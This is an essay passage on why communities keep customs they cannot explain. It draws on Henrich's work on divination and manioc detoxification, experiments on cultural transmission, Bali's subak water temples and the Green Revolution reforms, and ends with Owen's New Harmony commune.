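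Three things can push people's estimates above the true figure. The first is what they expect at the start. People who grow up believing in spirits, for example, will find it natural to consult them. The average belief settled at 11 per cent when the initial expectation was weak and at 22 or 34 per cent when it was stronger, because every generation began with the same expectation and no one lived long enough to unlearn it.

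Unreported failures also raise people's estimate of how often a practice works. Diviners advertise their successes, and a client who talks about a failure may seem to be doubting the custom. If a practice succeeds 10 times in 100 and people keep quiet about 60 per cent of the failures, others hear of 10 successes and 36 failures, so the practice seems to work about 22 per cent of the time.

Finally, people misread one another's behaviour. If a cure is worth twenty chickens and the sacrifice takes one chicken, it is worth trying whenever the chance of success is above 5 per cent. Sceptics who reason like the snake-avoider will therefore sacrifice chickens too, and children who watch them may take them for believers. The effect in the simulation was small. The average belief was 14.5 per cent when the benefit was ten times the cost, compared with about 9 per cent when it was five times the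 cost and few people tried the sacrifice.

None of these figures comes close to the villagers' 64 per cent, most likely because many sick people get better by themselves. If six patients in ten would recover without treatment, a worthless sacrifice will seem to work six times in ten, even if everyone reports every failure. To discover that the sacrifice is worthless, the villagers would have to compare patients who made one with similar patients who didn't, but by custom few patients go without a sacrifice. The simulated people don't make this comparison either. Hong and Henrich think this is realistic, because problems often solve themselves and people credit whatever striking thing happened just before.

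Hardly anyone in this account reasons badly. People trust their elders, learn from experience and try things that take little effort and might bring large benefits, yet they still end up with false beliefs. Hong and Henrich write that, as far as they know, no other animal wastes resources on anything like divination, probably because no other animal learns so much from its companions.

The mistake can harm people. A doctor in the area said that the main aim of local health education was to persuade people to go to hospital first, because those who tried traditional healing often arrived with a more dangerous illness, such as acute appendicitis. A practice can therefore survive for centuries without benefiting the people who follow it, or even while harming them.

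Predicting the sex of an unborn baby is a good test of divination, because guessing is right about half the time and everyone eventually learns the answer. Hong and a colleague collected predictions from Chinese historical texts, including oracle bone inscriptions and local histories, and found a reported success rate of about 90 per cent. If the methods were no better than guessing and writers recorded every success, they must have left out about eight in nine failures. Someone who had seen a method work half the time and then read these texts would reasonably raise their estimate of its accuracy, unless they suspected that failures were missing.

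The farmers who want to keep only the customs they can justify could therefore go wrong even if they accept a good track record as justification, because they might rely on the successes that people remember. They would do better to write down each prediction before anyone knows the result, and count them all. A method that was right nine times in ten would be wrong five or more times in its first ten births only about once in 600 trials, so the records would soon expose guesswork. For cures, they would also need to record what happened to patients who did nothing. The same records would justify keeping a custom that works for reasons nobody can see.

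## Detoxifying manioc without knowing why

The best-known example of such a custom is the detoxifying of manioc, also called cassava. Hundreds of millions of people in the tropics eat its roots, but many varieties contain enough cyanide to poison anyone who eats them unprepared. Making them safe takes days. The Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon live mainly on these "bitter" varieties, yet researchers have found among them none of the diseases that manioc causes elsewhere. Joseph Henrich, Hong's co-author on divination, argues that they owe their health to copying their elders faithfully, and that a woman who tried to improve the recipe by reasoning would poison her family.

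### Getting rid of the cyanide

An undamaged manioc root contains hardly any free cyanide. Its cells store linamarin, which is cyanide bound to a sugar, and their walls hold an enzyme that can break linamarin down. When an insect or a grater tears the cells, the two mix, and the linamarin turns into an unstable compound. The medical review *Konzo* explains that this compound decomposes by itself into acetone and hydrogen cyanide if the food is warm or not too acidic. Hydrogen cyanide dissolves in water and evaporates easily, so a cook can release it and then wash or heat it away.

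The order of the steps matters because heat destroys the enzyme. Boiling a whole root therefore traps much of the poison inside, and gut bacteria can release it later. According to *Evaluation of the health risks related to the presence of cyanogenic glycosides*, a European food-safety review, boiling, baking or frying fresh roots usually leaves at least half of the cyanide. This does little harm with "sweet" varieties, which contain less than about 100 milligrams per kilogram. But a bitter root that starts with 300 would typically still have at least 150 after boiling, more than a raw sweet root contains.

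Tukanoan women scrape and grate the roots, then wash the pulp to separate it into liquid, starch and fibre. They boil the liquid to make a drink, and leave the starch and fibre to stand for two more days before baking them into bread. The anthropologist Darna Dufour measured the cyanide at each stage and found that it kept falling. By her measurements, Amazonian methods typically remove 97 to 99 per cent of it, which would leave 3 to 9 of the original 300 milligrams.

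Other peoples rely on the same chemistry but use different steps. To make fufu, a dough eaten in much of Africa, cooks soak the roots, which breaks up the cells as grating does. *Toxic substances and antinutritional factors*, from the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization, gives figures for each stage.

| Stage of making fufu | Cyanide (mg per kg) | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh roots | 111.5 | 100% |
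| After soaking for three days | 19.4 | 17.4% |
| After drying for three days | 15.7 | 14.1% |
| Flour mixed with water | 2.5 | 2.2% |

Soaking does most of the work. The last drop is partly dilution, because the cook has added water.

Growers put up with bitter manioc because it gives them more food. *Why "Bitter" Cassava?* (Wilson and Dufour 2002) compared yields in ten Tukanoan gardens and a control garden. The bitter varieties produced more than the sweet ones, most likely because they resist insects or disease better. Women farmers in Africa have also told researchers that thieves are less interested in roots that take so much work to prepare.

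### The sceptical mother

The University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?* reproduces Henrich's argument from his book *The Secret of Our Success* (2016). A large dose of cyanide causes vomiting and diarrhoea soon after the meal. Small doses over many years can cause swelling of the thyroid gland, nerve damage and paralysed legs. Henrich says that boiling bitter manioc reduces the bitterness and prevents the quick symptoms, so the manioc seems safe to eat. A girl learning the full recipe has probably never seen anyone poisoned, because the recipe works, but she does see that it takes women about a quarter of their day.

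Henrich then imagines a self-reliant Tukanoan mother who examines the procedure and concludes that its purpose is to remove the bitter taste. She tries leaving out steps and finds that a much shorter method removes the bitterness just as well. She now has more time for her children, but years or decades later her family begins to fall ill. Henrich calls the steps *causally opaque*, meaning that the people who follow them can't see why they work.

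She would take a long time to discover her mistake from experience. Suppose eating manioc that has only been boiled gives each person a 2 per cent chance of paralysis over ten years, and the full recipe removes that risk. In a household of six, there is an 89 per cent chance that nobody falls ill in that time. Even among 100 people, there would be a 13 per cent chance of no cases. If somebody did fall ill, the family could easily blame something else, since they would have eaten the same food for years without trouble.

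In Henrich's account, nobody had to work out how to detoxify manioc. People copy healthy, successful families without knowing which of their habits make them so. If a household happens to use a safer method, others are more likely to copy it, and the method spreads. He thinks natural selection has therefore favoured people who trust inherited practice over their own judgement.

Experiments show that people do copy in this way. Psychologists show someone how to open a puzzle box using several actions, some of which plainly do nothing. Children and adults tend to repeat the useless actions too, even when they are alone and the experimenter has told them not to. Chimpanzees are more self-reliant. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* (O'Madagain and Tomasello, 2022) describes an experiment in which chimpanzees learned one way to solve a problem and then watched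 three others use a different one. The chimpanzees that were watching kept to their own method even when the new one would have brought a larger reward, whereas children switched.

Henrich also found that people often can't explain customs that protect them. Pregnant women in Fiji avoid certain fish, some of which can carry toxins that harm a fetus. When his team asked why, many women said they didn't know, or that it was the custom. Others said eating shark would give the baby rough skin. The women agreed closely about which fish to avoid but hardly at all about why, so they probably hadn't reasoned their way to the rule.

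### What happened when the crop moved

In a passage quoted on the blog The Scholar's Stage, Henrich says that Portuguese traders brought manioc to West Africa in the early seventeenth century, but not the Amazonian methods of preparing it. If individuals could easily work out these methods for themselves, he argues, Africans should soon have done so. Instead, he says, chronic poisoning remains a serious problem hundreds of years later. Some communities don't process the roots, and some process them in ways that increase the cyanide. Others have developed effective methods, but these are spreading slowly.

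The FAO reports that some processing methods did arrive with the plant, while people developed others locally and independently, sometimes from the way they prepared older crops. Many African methods remove about as much cyanide as Amazonian ones. Diets in the two regions also differ. The body needs sulphur from protein to neutralise cyanide, and Amazonian villagers get it from fish. During an epidemic of konzo, a paralysis of the legs caused by cyanide and a lack of protein, people on the coast of Mozambique were less affected than those inland, probably because they also ate fish. Nobody seems to have measured how much cyanide Amazonian villagers have in their blood, so their processing methods may explain only part of their good health.

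Some victims also had the right custom and gave it up. In *Shortcuts in cassava processing and risk of dietary cyanide exposure in Zaire*, Banea, Poulter and Rosling compared two neighbouring regions, one with konzo and one without. The region with konzo had begun to sell much more manioc after a new road connected it to the capital, and women in a hurry to sell soaked it for only one night. Women in the other region kept strictly to four nights.

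These women acted like Henrich's sceptical mother, but because of money and haste more than doubt. Their case suggests a weakness in relying on custom alone. When a buyer is leaving tomorrow, someone who knows that the extra nights of soaking prevent paralysis has a much stronger reason to wait than someone who knows only that people have always soaked manioc for four nights.

Custom can also fail when people follow it exactly. Manioc makes more cyanide in dry weather, so steps that were sufficient in a normal year may leave too much in a drought. Manioc flour from markets in northern Mozambique contained about 40 parts per million of cyanide in a normal year and between 100 and 200 in a drought year. The World Health Organization recommends no more than 10. Hungry people had also shortened the drying, and had less protein to protect them. A cook who understood the chemistry would know to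 process manioc longer in a drought, if she could wait that long.

### Bread that tastes better

Mercier and Morin, in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, doubt that Tukanoan women need much faith to detoxify manioc. The early steps remove most of the cyanide, and anyone can notice that the food becomes less bitter and stops making people violently sick. Only the final wait seems to have no purpose that the women could observe, so Mercier and Morin wrote to Dufour to ask whether it changes the taste.

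Dufour replied that it does. The mash ferments, which gives the bread a sourdough flavour and a more bread-like texture, and Tukanoans prefer both. People often comment on how well a particular woman makes bread. Dufour added that the last steps are "costly in time, but not effort". The women spend a quarter of their day on work whose results they can see, and they leave the mash for two days because they prefer the bread that way.

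This weakens Henrich's example considerably, because his sceptic would no longer want to drop the final step. But Mercier and Morin admit that the Tukanoans may have learned to like sour bread because their parents always made it. In that case, conformity may have come before the taste. They propose giving people from several cultures bread from rested and unrested manioc to see whether everyone prefers the rested kind.

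Even if everyone liked sour manioc bread, the women still wouldn't know that waiting before baking the mash protects their health. Someone who thought the wait was only for flavour might add something sour to fresh mash and bake it the same day. But liking sour bread requires no false belief, so customs that work through taste would be among the easiest for a rational society to keep.

Observation may also have shaped the early steps, since raw bitterness is a fairly good warning of poison. *Bitter taste in cassava roots correlates with cyanogenic glucoside levels* compared roots from varieties that farmers in Malawi call "cool" and "bitter". The cool roots averaged 29 milligrams of cyanide per kilogram and the bitter ones 153. The farmers judged individual roots more accurately when they tasted the tip. Their categories overlapped, though, with some cool roots as high as 123 and some bitter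 ones as low as 22, and the study provides little evidence on whether taste still gives a warning after boiling.

Archaeologists have suggested a simpler origin for manioc detoxification. Manioc roots rot soon after harvest, so people may first have grated and dried sweet varieties to make food that would keep. After that, it mattered less whether a plant was poisonous, and the more toxic varieties could spread because they yielded more. If so, detoxification began as a by-product of storage, and nobody had to discover it by trial and error with poisonous roots or follow a long recipe on trust before it had an obvious use.

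### Which reasoner loses

The mother in Henrich's example makes the mistake of judging the custom's instructions only by her own theory and ignoring the evidence that her neighbours follow them and are healthy. It would be strange to call her governed by reason when she leaves out this evidence.

Suppose she has no idea what the final wait does. If waiting is a burden of 1 to her and poisoning her family would be a loss of 1,000, she should, like the snake-avoider, take the precaution as long as she thinks there is more than one chance in a thousand that it protects them. She knows that the root is poisonous and that everybody who eats it waits, so she can hardly put the chance lower than that. Grating and washing are a much greater burden, say 100, so she needs to think there is more than one chance in ten that they matter, but she can taste the difference they make.

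The example therefore defeats farmers who keep only the customs they can explain. Those who accept a track record would keep their manioc recipe.

They would also keep some worthless customs, as divination shows. A custom's survival is stronger evidence that it works when there is a known danger, when people who skip the custom fare worse, and when it is so burdensome that households would gladly have dropped it. A farmer could weigh these things without knowing any chemistry, though she would sometimes be wrong.

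The Scholar's Stage connects Henrich's argument to the English writer G. K. Chesterton's rule that a reformer who sees no use for a fence across a road should not remove it until he has found out what it is for. The rule is sensible, but it would not have saved the manioc mother, because she had found one real purpose of the recipe and wrongly thought it was the only one. A better version would have the reformer ask how sure he is that he has found every purpose, and how soon he would notice if he hadn't.

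Traditions also need to have been tested in conditions like the present ones. The Scholar's Stage points out that industrial societies now change within two or three generations, so the conditions a useful custom suits may be gone by the time it develops. People in such societies may have little choice but to reason. John Stuart Mill had a similar concern, complaining in a line quoted by the University of Notre Dame that someone who follows a practice without knowing why has "a dead dogma, not a living truth". The manioc recipe has this problem, since people who don't know why it works can't sensibly adjust it in a drought.

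Detoxifying manioc works just as well when the baker knows why it works, unlike swearing an oath on an ancestor's grave. The difficulty for a rational society would be surviving until somebody discovered the chemistry. After that, it could keep the whole benefit of the practice and might improve on it.

### Wheels, arrowheads and bows

In 2019, Maxime Derex and colleagues tested whether a technology can improve without its makers understanding it. Their wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could slide along it. Participants set the positions of the weights on a computer, trying to make the wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. Each had five attempts, then passed on their last two designs, with their speeds, to the next person in a chain of five.

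Two things determine how fast the wheel goes. It speeds up more easily if the weights are near the hub, and it gets a better start if they are placed so that the wheel is unbalanced in the right direction. After their attempts, the participants predicted which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster. The wheels improved along the chains, but the participants' understanding did not. In some chains people also passed on a written theory, which could make things worse because an incomplete theory discouraged the next person from exploring.

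François Osiurak and colleagues repeated part of the experiment and reached a different conclusion. They found that people who worked on the wheel came to understand it better than those who didn't. They argued that the ability to reason about physical objects is essential to improving technology and to learning from other people's designs.

Högberg, Lombard and colleagues ran the wheel experiment a third time, with 90 participants at the University of Gothenburg (*Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, 2024). Again the wheels became faster. The written theories also improved over the first four people in each chain, and better theories were associated with faster wheels. But scores on the ten-pair test were unrelated to either. Högberg and colleagues concluded that the test was flawed because it asked participants to compare pictures of wheels,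 when they had practised building them. If so, Derex's participants may have learned more than their scores showed.

The correlation between better theories and faster wheels does not prove that the theories helped, because someone who inherits two fast wheels can describe where the weights are. Högberg and colleagues also point out that the participants had learned some physics at school and never touched the wheel, and that some were surprised that it was real. They doubt that the experiment reveals much about how early humans thought.

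The wheel experiment is also a poor model of manioc processing. People can see within seconds whether a change to a wheel improved it, so they can make progress by keeping whatever works, whether or not they understand why. The effects of a change to the manioc recipe may take ten years to appear. All three experiments study the easier problem, in which results appear quickly.

Another experiment suggests that people learn little from others' failures, even when they can see them. Nakawake and Kobayashi (2022), in *Negative observational learning might play a limited role in the cultural evolution*, asked people to design virtual arrowheads. In the second round, those who could see better designs than their own averaged 822 out of 1,000, compared with 626 for those who worked alone. Those who could see only worse designs averaged 638, although they spent as long studying them as the first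 group spent on the better ones. Simple computer programs did gain from others' failures, at least in some rounds. An ideal reasoner in a manioc village would likewise learn from the families who fell ill, and would depend less than real people do on having someone successful to copy.

The Hadza of Tanzania get most of their meat by hunting with bows. Harris, Boyd and Wood (2021), in *The role of causal knowledge in the evolution of traditional technology*, asked skilled Hadza bow-makers how changes in a bow's design affect its performance, and compared their answers with engineering research. The bow-makers understood some of the trade-offs but not others, and some of their choices seemed to follow local norms. Older men didn't know significantly more than younger ones, and no individuals stood out as experts.

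In a comment on the study, Henrich took the results to suggest that sophisticated technology can evolve without complete causal understanding. But the bow-makers did understand part of what they were doing, and the study can't show how much their ancestors understood when they improved the design. A rational society doesn't need complete understanding to keep using a bow either. Its members could copy the usual design because the bows shoot well, and try variations when they had wood to spare.

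O'Madagain and Tomasello argue that sharing reasons makes culture improve faster. Someone who learns to gut a fish by watching has to guess which other fish the method suits, while someone who hears the rule and the reason for it can apply the method more widely. People who exchange reasons can also adopt a new method because the argument for it is good, before it has become common or made anyone successful. This fits the wheel experiments, where a good theory might speed up improvement and a bad one might slow it down.

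### Keeping the varieties

Manioc growers depend on other customs besides processing. They plant the crop from pieces of stem, so each new plant is a clone of the last, and a single disease can kill a whole field of clones. A farmer who thought only of this year's harvest would plant the variety that yields most and pull up any seedling that appeared by chance.

Amazonian farmers generally let some chance seedlings grow instead and add the good ones to their stock, which brings in new genetic combinations. Among the Piaroa of Venezuela, Heckler and Zent (2008), in *Piaroa Manioc Varietals*, counted 113 named varieties. They concluded that no single motive could explain so many, and that practical and ecological reasons were only part of the explanation. The varieties also matter in Piaroa social life.

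In 2025 Logan Kistler and colleagues reported in *Science* on how such customs have affected the crop, using 573 genomes from manioc and its wild relatives. Plants from distant places were often closely related, as one would expect if farmers had passed cuttings from hand to hand. The crop had also kept a great deal of genetic diversity despite thousands of years of cloning. Interviews with Indigenous farmers in Brazil helped explain this diversity. Among the Waurá, for example, growers plant several varieties together in a ceremonial mound called the House of Kukurro, where the plants can cross and produce new seedlings.

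The benefit is as hard to see as the danger of half-processed manioc, since diversity protects a village mainly against diseases that have not yet arrived. Still, the farmers recognise seedlings, judge their roots and decide which to keep, and the ceremony gives them more to choose from. In Gabon, where manioc arrived more recently, some farmers also select among seedlings, while others uproot every one they find. A rational village that understood breeding could plant a mixed mound without any ceremony, though it would have to remember to do so even in years when nothing had gone wrong. Each household can do this on its own, whereas some farming rituals, such as those of Bali's rice terraces, help only if neighbours observe them together.

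## Bali's water temples and the rice reforms

Rice farmers on the Indonesian island of Bali share their water and their pests, so a household's best planting date depends on when its neighbours plant. Farmers who draw on the same water source belong to an association called a *subak*. Subaks have existed since at least the eleventh century. Each has 50 to 400 farmers, who work from 4 to more than 800 hectares (Brooks, Reyes-García and Burnside, 2017, *Re-examining balinese subaks through the lens of cultural multilevel selection*). The members elect a head, maintain the canals, and fine people who steal water or miss meetings. In serious cases they can cut off a member's water or expel him.

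The Balinese regard the water as a gift from the Goddess of the Lake, and the canals have a network of temples and shrines dedicated to her and to gods of farming. The Manuaba weir on the Petanu river has its own shrine and supplies ten subaks covering 350 hectares. Below it, two temples each serve one block of terraces, and both congregations also belong to a larger temple representing the whole system. Representatives of the ten subaks meet there once a year to decide what to plant and when. Subak members also take offerings each year to the Batur temple, beside the crater lake, where priests settle disputes and advise them when to start planting.

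### Two farmers on one canal

Rice needs the most water at the start, when farmers have to soak the dry fields. If everyone along a river plants at once, there isn't enough. If they plant at different times, some field always has a crop, and rats, insects and plant diseases move from one field to the next. When all the farmers in an area harvest together and then leave their fields fallow, the pests lose their food. Lansing and Miller (2004), in *Cooperation, Games, and Ecological Feedback*, report that pests take about 1 per cent of the crop where farmers synchronise and more than 50 per cent where they plant continually.

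The anthropologist J. Stephen Lansing and the economist John Miller reduce the problem to two farmers, one upstream of the other. Suppose each farmer's full harvest is 100 sacks. If they plant on the same date, the upstream farmer takes the water he needs and the downstream farmer loses 30 sacks for lack of water. If they plant on different dates, both have enough water, but they lose equal numbers of sacks to pests.

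| Each farmer's loss to pests if they plant apart | Planting together: upstream, downstream | Total | Planting apart: upstream, downstream | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100, 70 | 170 | 60, 60 | 120 |
| 25 | 100, 70 | 170 | 75, 75 | 150 |
| 10 | 100, 70 | 170 | 90, 90 | 180 |

The upstream farmer always prefers to plant together, because he never runs short of water. The downstream farmer agrees only if pests would otherwise take at least 30 sacks from him, the amount he would lose to a water shortage. Planting together increases their combined harvest whenever pests would otherwise take more than half that amount from each farmer, because pests harm both and a water shortage harms only the downstream farmer.

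When pests take 25 sacks, the upstream farmer tries to match his neighbour's planting date, while the downstream farmer tries to avoid planting at the same time. If both end up guessing, they average 87.5 and 72.5 sacks respectively. The upstream farmer can do better by passing on some of his water. If he gives up 10 sacks so that his neighbour loses only 20, they harvest 90 and 80, and neither wants to change his date. Worse pests could also end the conflict. If the loss rose from 25 to 40 sacks, the downstream farmer would choose to plant at the same time as his neighbour, and their average total would rise from 160 to 170, although he would be slightly worse off.

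Balinese farmers seem to understand this trade-off. In 1998 researchers asked 150 of them, in ten subaks, whether pests or water shortages were worse. Farmers near the top of their subak's canals worried about equally about both, while those in the middle and at the bottom worried almost entirely about water. In recorded meetings between subaks, the heads also agreed to synchronise planting more in years with many pests and less in years with little rain. These farmers seem to know how their custom protects them, unlike the Tukanoan women who rest their manioc mash.

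The agreement is harder to keep with hundreds of farmers than with two. One upstream farmer who takes extra water barely changes the number of pests, so he gains as long as the others keep to the plan. The subaks' fines exist partly to solve this collective-action problem.

### The reforms

In the early 1970s Indonesia was struggling to feed its growing population and adopted the methods of the Green Revolution, an international effort to raise harvests with new crop varieties, fertiliser and pesticide. On the advice of consultants from the Asian Development Bank, the government required Balinese farmers to plant fast-maturing rice two or three times a year. The subaks lost the right to set their own schedules. By 1977 farmers had planted 70 per cent of the terraces in south-central Bali with the new rice.

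Harvests rose at first, but within two years agricultural workers were reporting "chaos in water scheduling" and "explosions of pest populations". An insect, the brown planthopper, destroyed crops, so the authorities introduced a rice that resisted it. The tungro virus then attacked that rice, and a fungus attacked its replacement. Between 1982 and 1985 output dropped sharply, and in some areas pests destroyed almost the entire crop. Farmers remember the period as *poso*, a time of hunger and failed harvests.

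*Adaptive self-organization of Bali's ancient rice terraces* (Lansing, Thurner and colleagues, 2017) quotes a 1985 report from the public works department in Tabanan, Bali's largest rice-growing district. The department blamed the pests on farmers planting year-round where they had enough water and without a common schedule where they didn't. Harvests began to recover only when farmers went back to planting together, as the bank's own evaluation team later acknowledged.

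This is weaker evidence for the temples than it appears, because the reforms changed the seeds, the chemicals and the timing at once. The new varieties tend to be more vulnerable to pests, and pesticides also kill the insects that eat pests. The anthropologist Andrew Vayda has argued that the two main insect pests of the period were much less of a threat before the reforms, and that Lansing never properly considered other explanations for the outbreaks.

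Later events help to separate the causes. For *Changing Realities* (2010), Lorenzen and Lorenzen spent 18 months among six subaks in south-central Bali and sharecropped a field there. Farmers still used high-yielding rice and chemical fertiliser. They harvested five crops in two years, up from two, and Bali produced 5.8 tonnes per hectare against a national average of 5. But the six subaks started their seasons three weeks apart to avoid a water shortage at ploughing time, and the head of each subak set a period of one or two weeks for transplanting seedlings.

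Lorenzen and Lorenzen also say that yields rose continuously, which is hard to reconcile with the losses of the early 1980s unless those were local or brief. In *Perseverance in the face of change*, a thesis on the same subaks, Pushparajah Lorenzen describes an initial disruption from which they recovered. So the new rice succeeded in the end, and the harmful mistake was probably to abolish the shared schedule along with the old seeds.

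### Simulating the river

Lansing had begun studying the temples' role in irrigation in 1983 and tried to tell development officials about it. According to *Old Ways Restored after 'Experts' Fail*, a 1994 *Boston Globe* report, Western specialists had dismissed the temple schedules as a "rice cult", and the bank paid him little attention until he began working with the ecologist James Kremer.

Their computer model, published in 1993, covered 172 subaks along two rivers. It calculated rainfall and runoff by season and altitude, the growth of different kinds of rice, and how pests bred and spread. Lansing and Kremer compared seven ways of managing the planting, from one shared schedule to a separate one for each subak. With 172 separate schedules, pests eventually destroyed up to the whole crop, while with a single schedule the farmers ran out of water. Only coordination at an intermediate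 scale controlled both pests and water shortages. The temples worked at this scale, according to teaching material from the American research centre SESYNC. The result held for both traditional rice and the new varieties. When Lansing and Kremer checked the model against two real harvests in 1989, the correlation between predicted and actual yields was about 0.90.

They then removed the planner. Each simulated subak compared its harvest with those of its four nearest neighbours and copied the schedule of whichever did best. Within ten simulated years the subaks settled into groups much like those the temples organise. But when Lansing and Miller ran the same model with milder pests, only a few adjacent fields coordinated, so the pattern depends on pests being bad enough to make cooperation worthwhile. Lansing therefore overstated the result when he told the Santa Fe Institute (2012) that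 it was "almost impossible not to grow a water temple system".

The 2017 study simulated 10,000 individual farms on a grid. Each farm started with one of four planting schedules, assigned at random, and then copied its most successful neighbour, while a small fraction switched schedules at random. A farm's harvest is 5 minus its losses to pests and water shortage. At the settings Lansing and colleagues illustrate, the loss to pests is 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + the share of nearby farms on the same schedule), and the loss to water shortage is 9.6 times the share of all farms on that schedule.

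| Pattern of planting | Loss to pests | Loss to thirst | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random: a quarter of nearby farms and a quarter of all farms share the schedule | 1.43 | 2.40 | 1.17 |
| Patches: all nearby farms and a quarter of all farms share it | 0.45 | 2.40 | 2.15 |
| Everyone on one schedule | 0.45 | 9.60 | None |

Patches are better than either extreme, and the simulated farms formed them within ten rounds, or five years at two crops a year. Farms that copied the majority of their neighbours did almost as well as those that copied the neighbour with the best harvest. Farms that copied a random neighbour did worse.

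Lansing and colleagues compared these patches with satellite images of six rice-growing regions. A field's colour in the images shows whether it is flooded, growing, ready for harvest or drained. In both the model and the images, small patches were common and large ones rare, in about the same proportions. Each doubling of a size threshold roughly halved the number of patches above it. The links between distant fields were also similar in the model and the images.

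The match is less impressive than it sounds, because the model fits the images only when the pressures from pests and water are close to balanced, and the researchers identified the right balance partly by looking for that fit. They also acknowledge that such patterns have many possible causes. Their model contains no temples, calendars or gods. If it is right, farmers could find a good schedule by watching one another's harvests, and the religion needs some other explanation.

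### Kings and landlords

In Lansing's account, Balinese farmers built and ran this system themselves, without rulers. Several specialists on Bali disagree. Schulte Nordholt, drawing on archives and long fieldwork in the former kingdom of Mengwi, argues in *Dams and Dynasty, and the Colonial Transformation of Balinese Irrigation Management* (2010) that large-scale irrigation there depended largely on the ruling dynasty. The anthropologist Brigitta Hauser-Schäublin raised similar objections in *The precolonial balinese state reconsidered* (2003).

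In *Land Donations and the Gift of Water* (2011), she examined palm-leaf manuscripts kept in the Batur temple. They show that the temple was one of the most important landowners in Bali, allied with ruling houses, and that villagers owed it part of their annual surplus. Rulers could also use water against their enemies by diverting it from the enemies' fields, or by damming the river and then breaking the dam to flood them. Where water was scarce, downstream subaks often asked the king to intervene, and he issued written rules on which subak could draw water and when.

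Lansing and his colleague Therese de Vet replied to their critics in 2012. They used colonial reports and a Balinese poem to argue that farmers had managed irrigation without their lords, and quoted officials who described rats and mice invading the fields long before the reforms. They also reported that their surveys in the 1990s had found far fewer pests of every kind in subaks that left their fields fallow together. Hauser-Schäublin answered in *Comment on Lansing/de Vet’s paper* (2012) that they picked the sources that suited them, relying on a poem as history while rejecting her chronicles as myth. She pointed out that the rats did not answer Vayda, who had been writing about two insects. She also objected that although the word "subak" is nine centuries old, the institution may have changed in that time.

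Her argument about rats is the stronger one, but she doesn't discuss the insect surveys, which are relevant evidence. On the kings, *'Comment' on B. Hauser-Schaublin 'The Pre-colonial Balinese state reconsidered'* (2003) seems right to call her evidence a useful corrective that leaves much of Lansing's model intact. Hauser-Schäublin herself describes a Balinese state that alternated between strong and weak central control, so farmers may have managed a river in one generation and a king's officer may have managed it in the next. She also agrees that within a subak, high rank did not entitle anyone to more water.

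If she and Schulte Nordholt are right, a ruler who could punish people once backed up belief in the goddess, much as Hobbes would have recommended, and the belief also benefited a landlord. But Dutch colonisers abolished the Balinese kingships in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, and the subaks still coordinate their planting, so they do not need kings to do so today.

### What belief in the goddess adds

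*Relating traditional and academic ecological knowledge* describes the reforms as "allegedly rational", and the qualification is fair. The reformers had good evidence that their new rice yielded more, but much less evidence that the timing of planting didn't matter, and good reason to suspect it did. According to Libarynth's *Priests and programmers*, notes on Lansing's book about the temples, some Balinese terraces appear to have been in continuous use for a thousand years or more, while irrigated land elsewhere gradually loses its fertility. A few years' trial on one river would have shown the reformers their mistake. They assumed that a practice that looked religious was only religious, but the farmers who met in the temples were weighing pest control against water supply.

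When planting together suits all the farmers, they need only agree on a date, and any respected body could announce one without a goddess. Lansing and Miller point out that such a body needs no power of enforcement, because each farmer does best by following its advice. A planning office could have done this too, once a model had supplied the missing knowledge. By 1994 Lansing was working with programmers and Indonesian officials on a version of the model for farmers and agricultural advisers, meant to fit new rice varieties into the old system. The farmers would still need some way to tell the office when a canal had collapsed or the rains had failed.

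Belief may matter more where interests conflict. If the water belongs to the goddess, an upstream farmer can't claim it because it reaches him first, and giving some up doesn't mean yielding to a rival. Brooks and colleagues suggest that people who take the rituals to heart need less policing. Lansing found that farmers in upstream subaks admit they are often tempted to take a little extra water but rarely do so, and then usually only from the smallest canals, where policing would be hardest.

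A planning office could not easily produce that restraint. But the subaks also impose fines, so they don't rely on restraint alone. Maintaining it also demands a lot from households, and Lansing describes the offerings for the yearly farming rites as "a relentless series of obligations." Farmers who didn't believe in the goddess could spend some of the time the offerings take inspecting the canals.

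Belief also kept the temples going when they had no practical use. During the reforms, farmers' faith did not stop them from giving up the shared planting dates on government orders, but they never gave up the ceremonies, so the temples and their congregations were still there when farmers wanted to coordinate again. A planning office that no longer had any work to do would probably have closed. Farmers guided only by reason could keep an idle committee going if they remembered why they might need it, but each year without pests would make the meetings seem less worthwhile.

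A more recent survey suggests that cooperation depends on much more than shared goals and rules. In *Averting Evolutionary Suicide from the Tragedy of the Commons*, Lansing, Chung and colleagues (2021) surveyed 496 farmers in 20 subaks with the same goals and rules. In 16 of them, farmers generally synchronised their planting, maintained the canals, and attended meetings and rituals. People at subak meetings address one another as equals, without the forms of speech that mark caste, though a secular committee could also do this.

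The other four subaks were in difficulty. Mantring had frequent water theft, poorly synchronised planting and the lowest harvests of all. In Kulub Atas the main canal needed repair and members disliked the head, but farmers rated their subak's condition close to average. Betuas and Selukat had plenty of water from eleven springs, but speculators had bought up land there ahead of a new coastal highway, and many farmers now rented fields they had once owned. The heads of both subaks said they were in danger of collapse. The survey can't show whether attending rituals makes people cooperate or whether people who cooperate also attend. But the trouble in Betuas and Selukat began when the road came and the farmers lost their land, and it didn't depend on anyone first losing their belief in the goddess.

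## Religious and secular communes

Balinese farmers inherit their temples along with their fields, so nobody can compare them with similar farmers who started out without a goddess. A rough version of that comparison is possible in the nineteenth-century United States, where hundreds of groups founded *communes*, settlements whose members chose to live together and share much of their work and property. Some groups wanted to obey God and others wanted to live by reason.

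### New Harmony

The best-known attempt to live by reason began in 1825, when Robert Owen, a Welsh manufacturer, bought a village in Indiana. He had made his name at New Lanark in Scotland, where he ran a cotton mill and opened schools for his workers' children. He believed that circumstances form people's characters, so nobody deserves praise or blame. He thought religion, private property and conventional marriage had made people selfish, and a "rational system of society" would teach them to cooperate.

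The village soon had about 800 inhabitants. Its first constitution admitted almost anyone who applied except Black people, who could be accepted only as helpers. Members earned credit for their work, which they used to get goods from a common store, and could leave at a week's notice. In February 1826 they adopted a second constitution, which gave people of the same age the same food, clothing, housing and schooling, whatever work they did.

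Within weeks the members were asking Owen to run the village himself. They quarrelled over who was working and who wasn't, and rewrote their rules several times. Members who disliked Owen's attacks on religion formed a separate community nearby, and some English farmers formed another. Owen fell out over money with his main partner, the geologist William Maclure. By the spring of 1827 communal life had ended, and Owen had lost most of his fortune.

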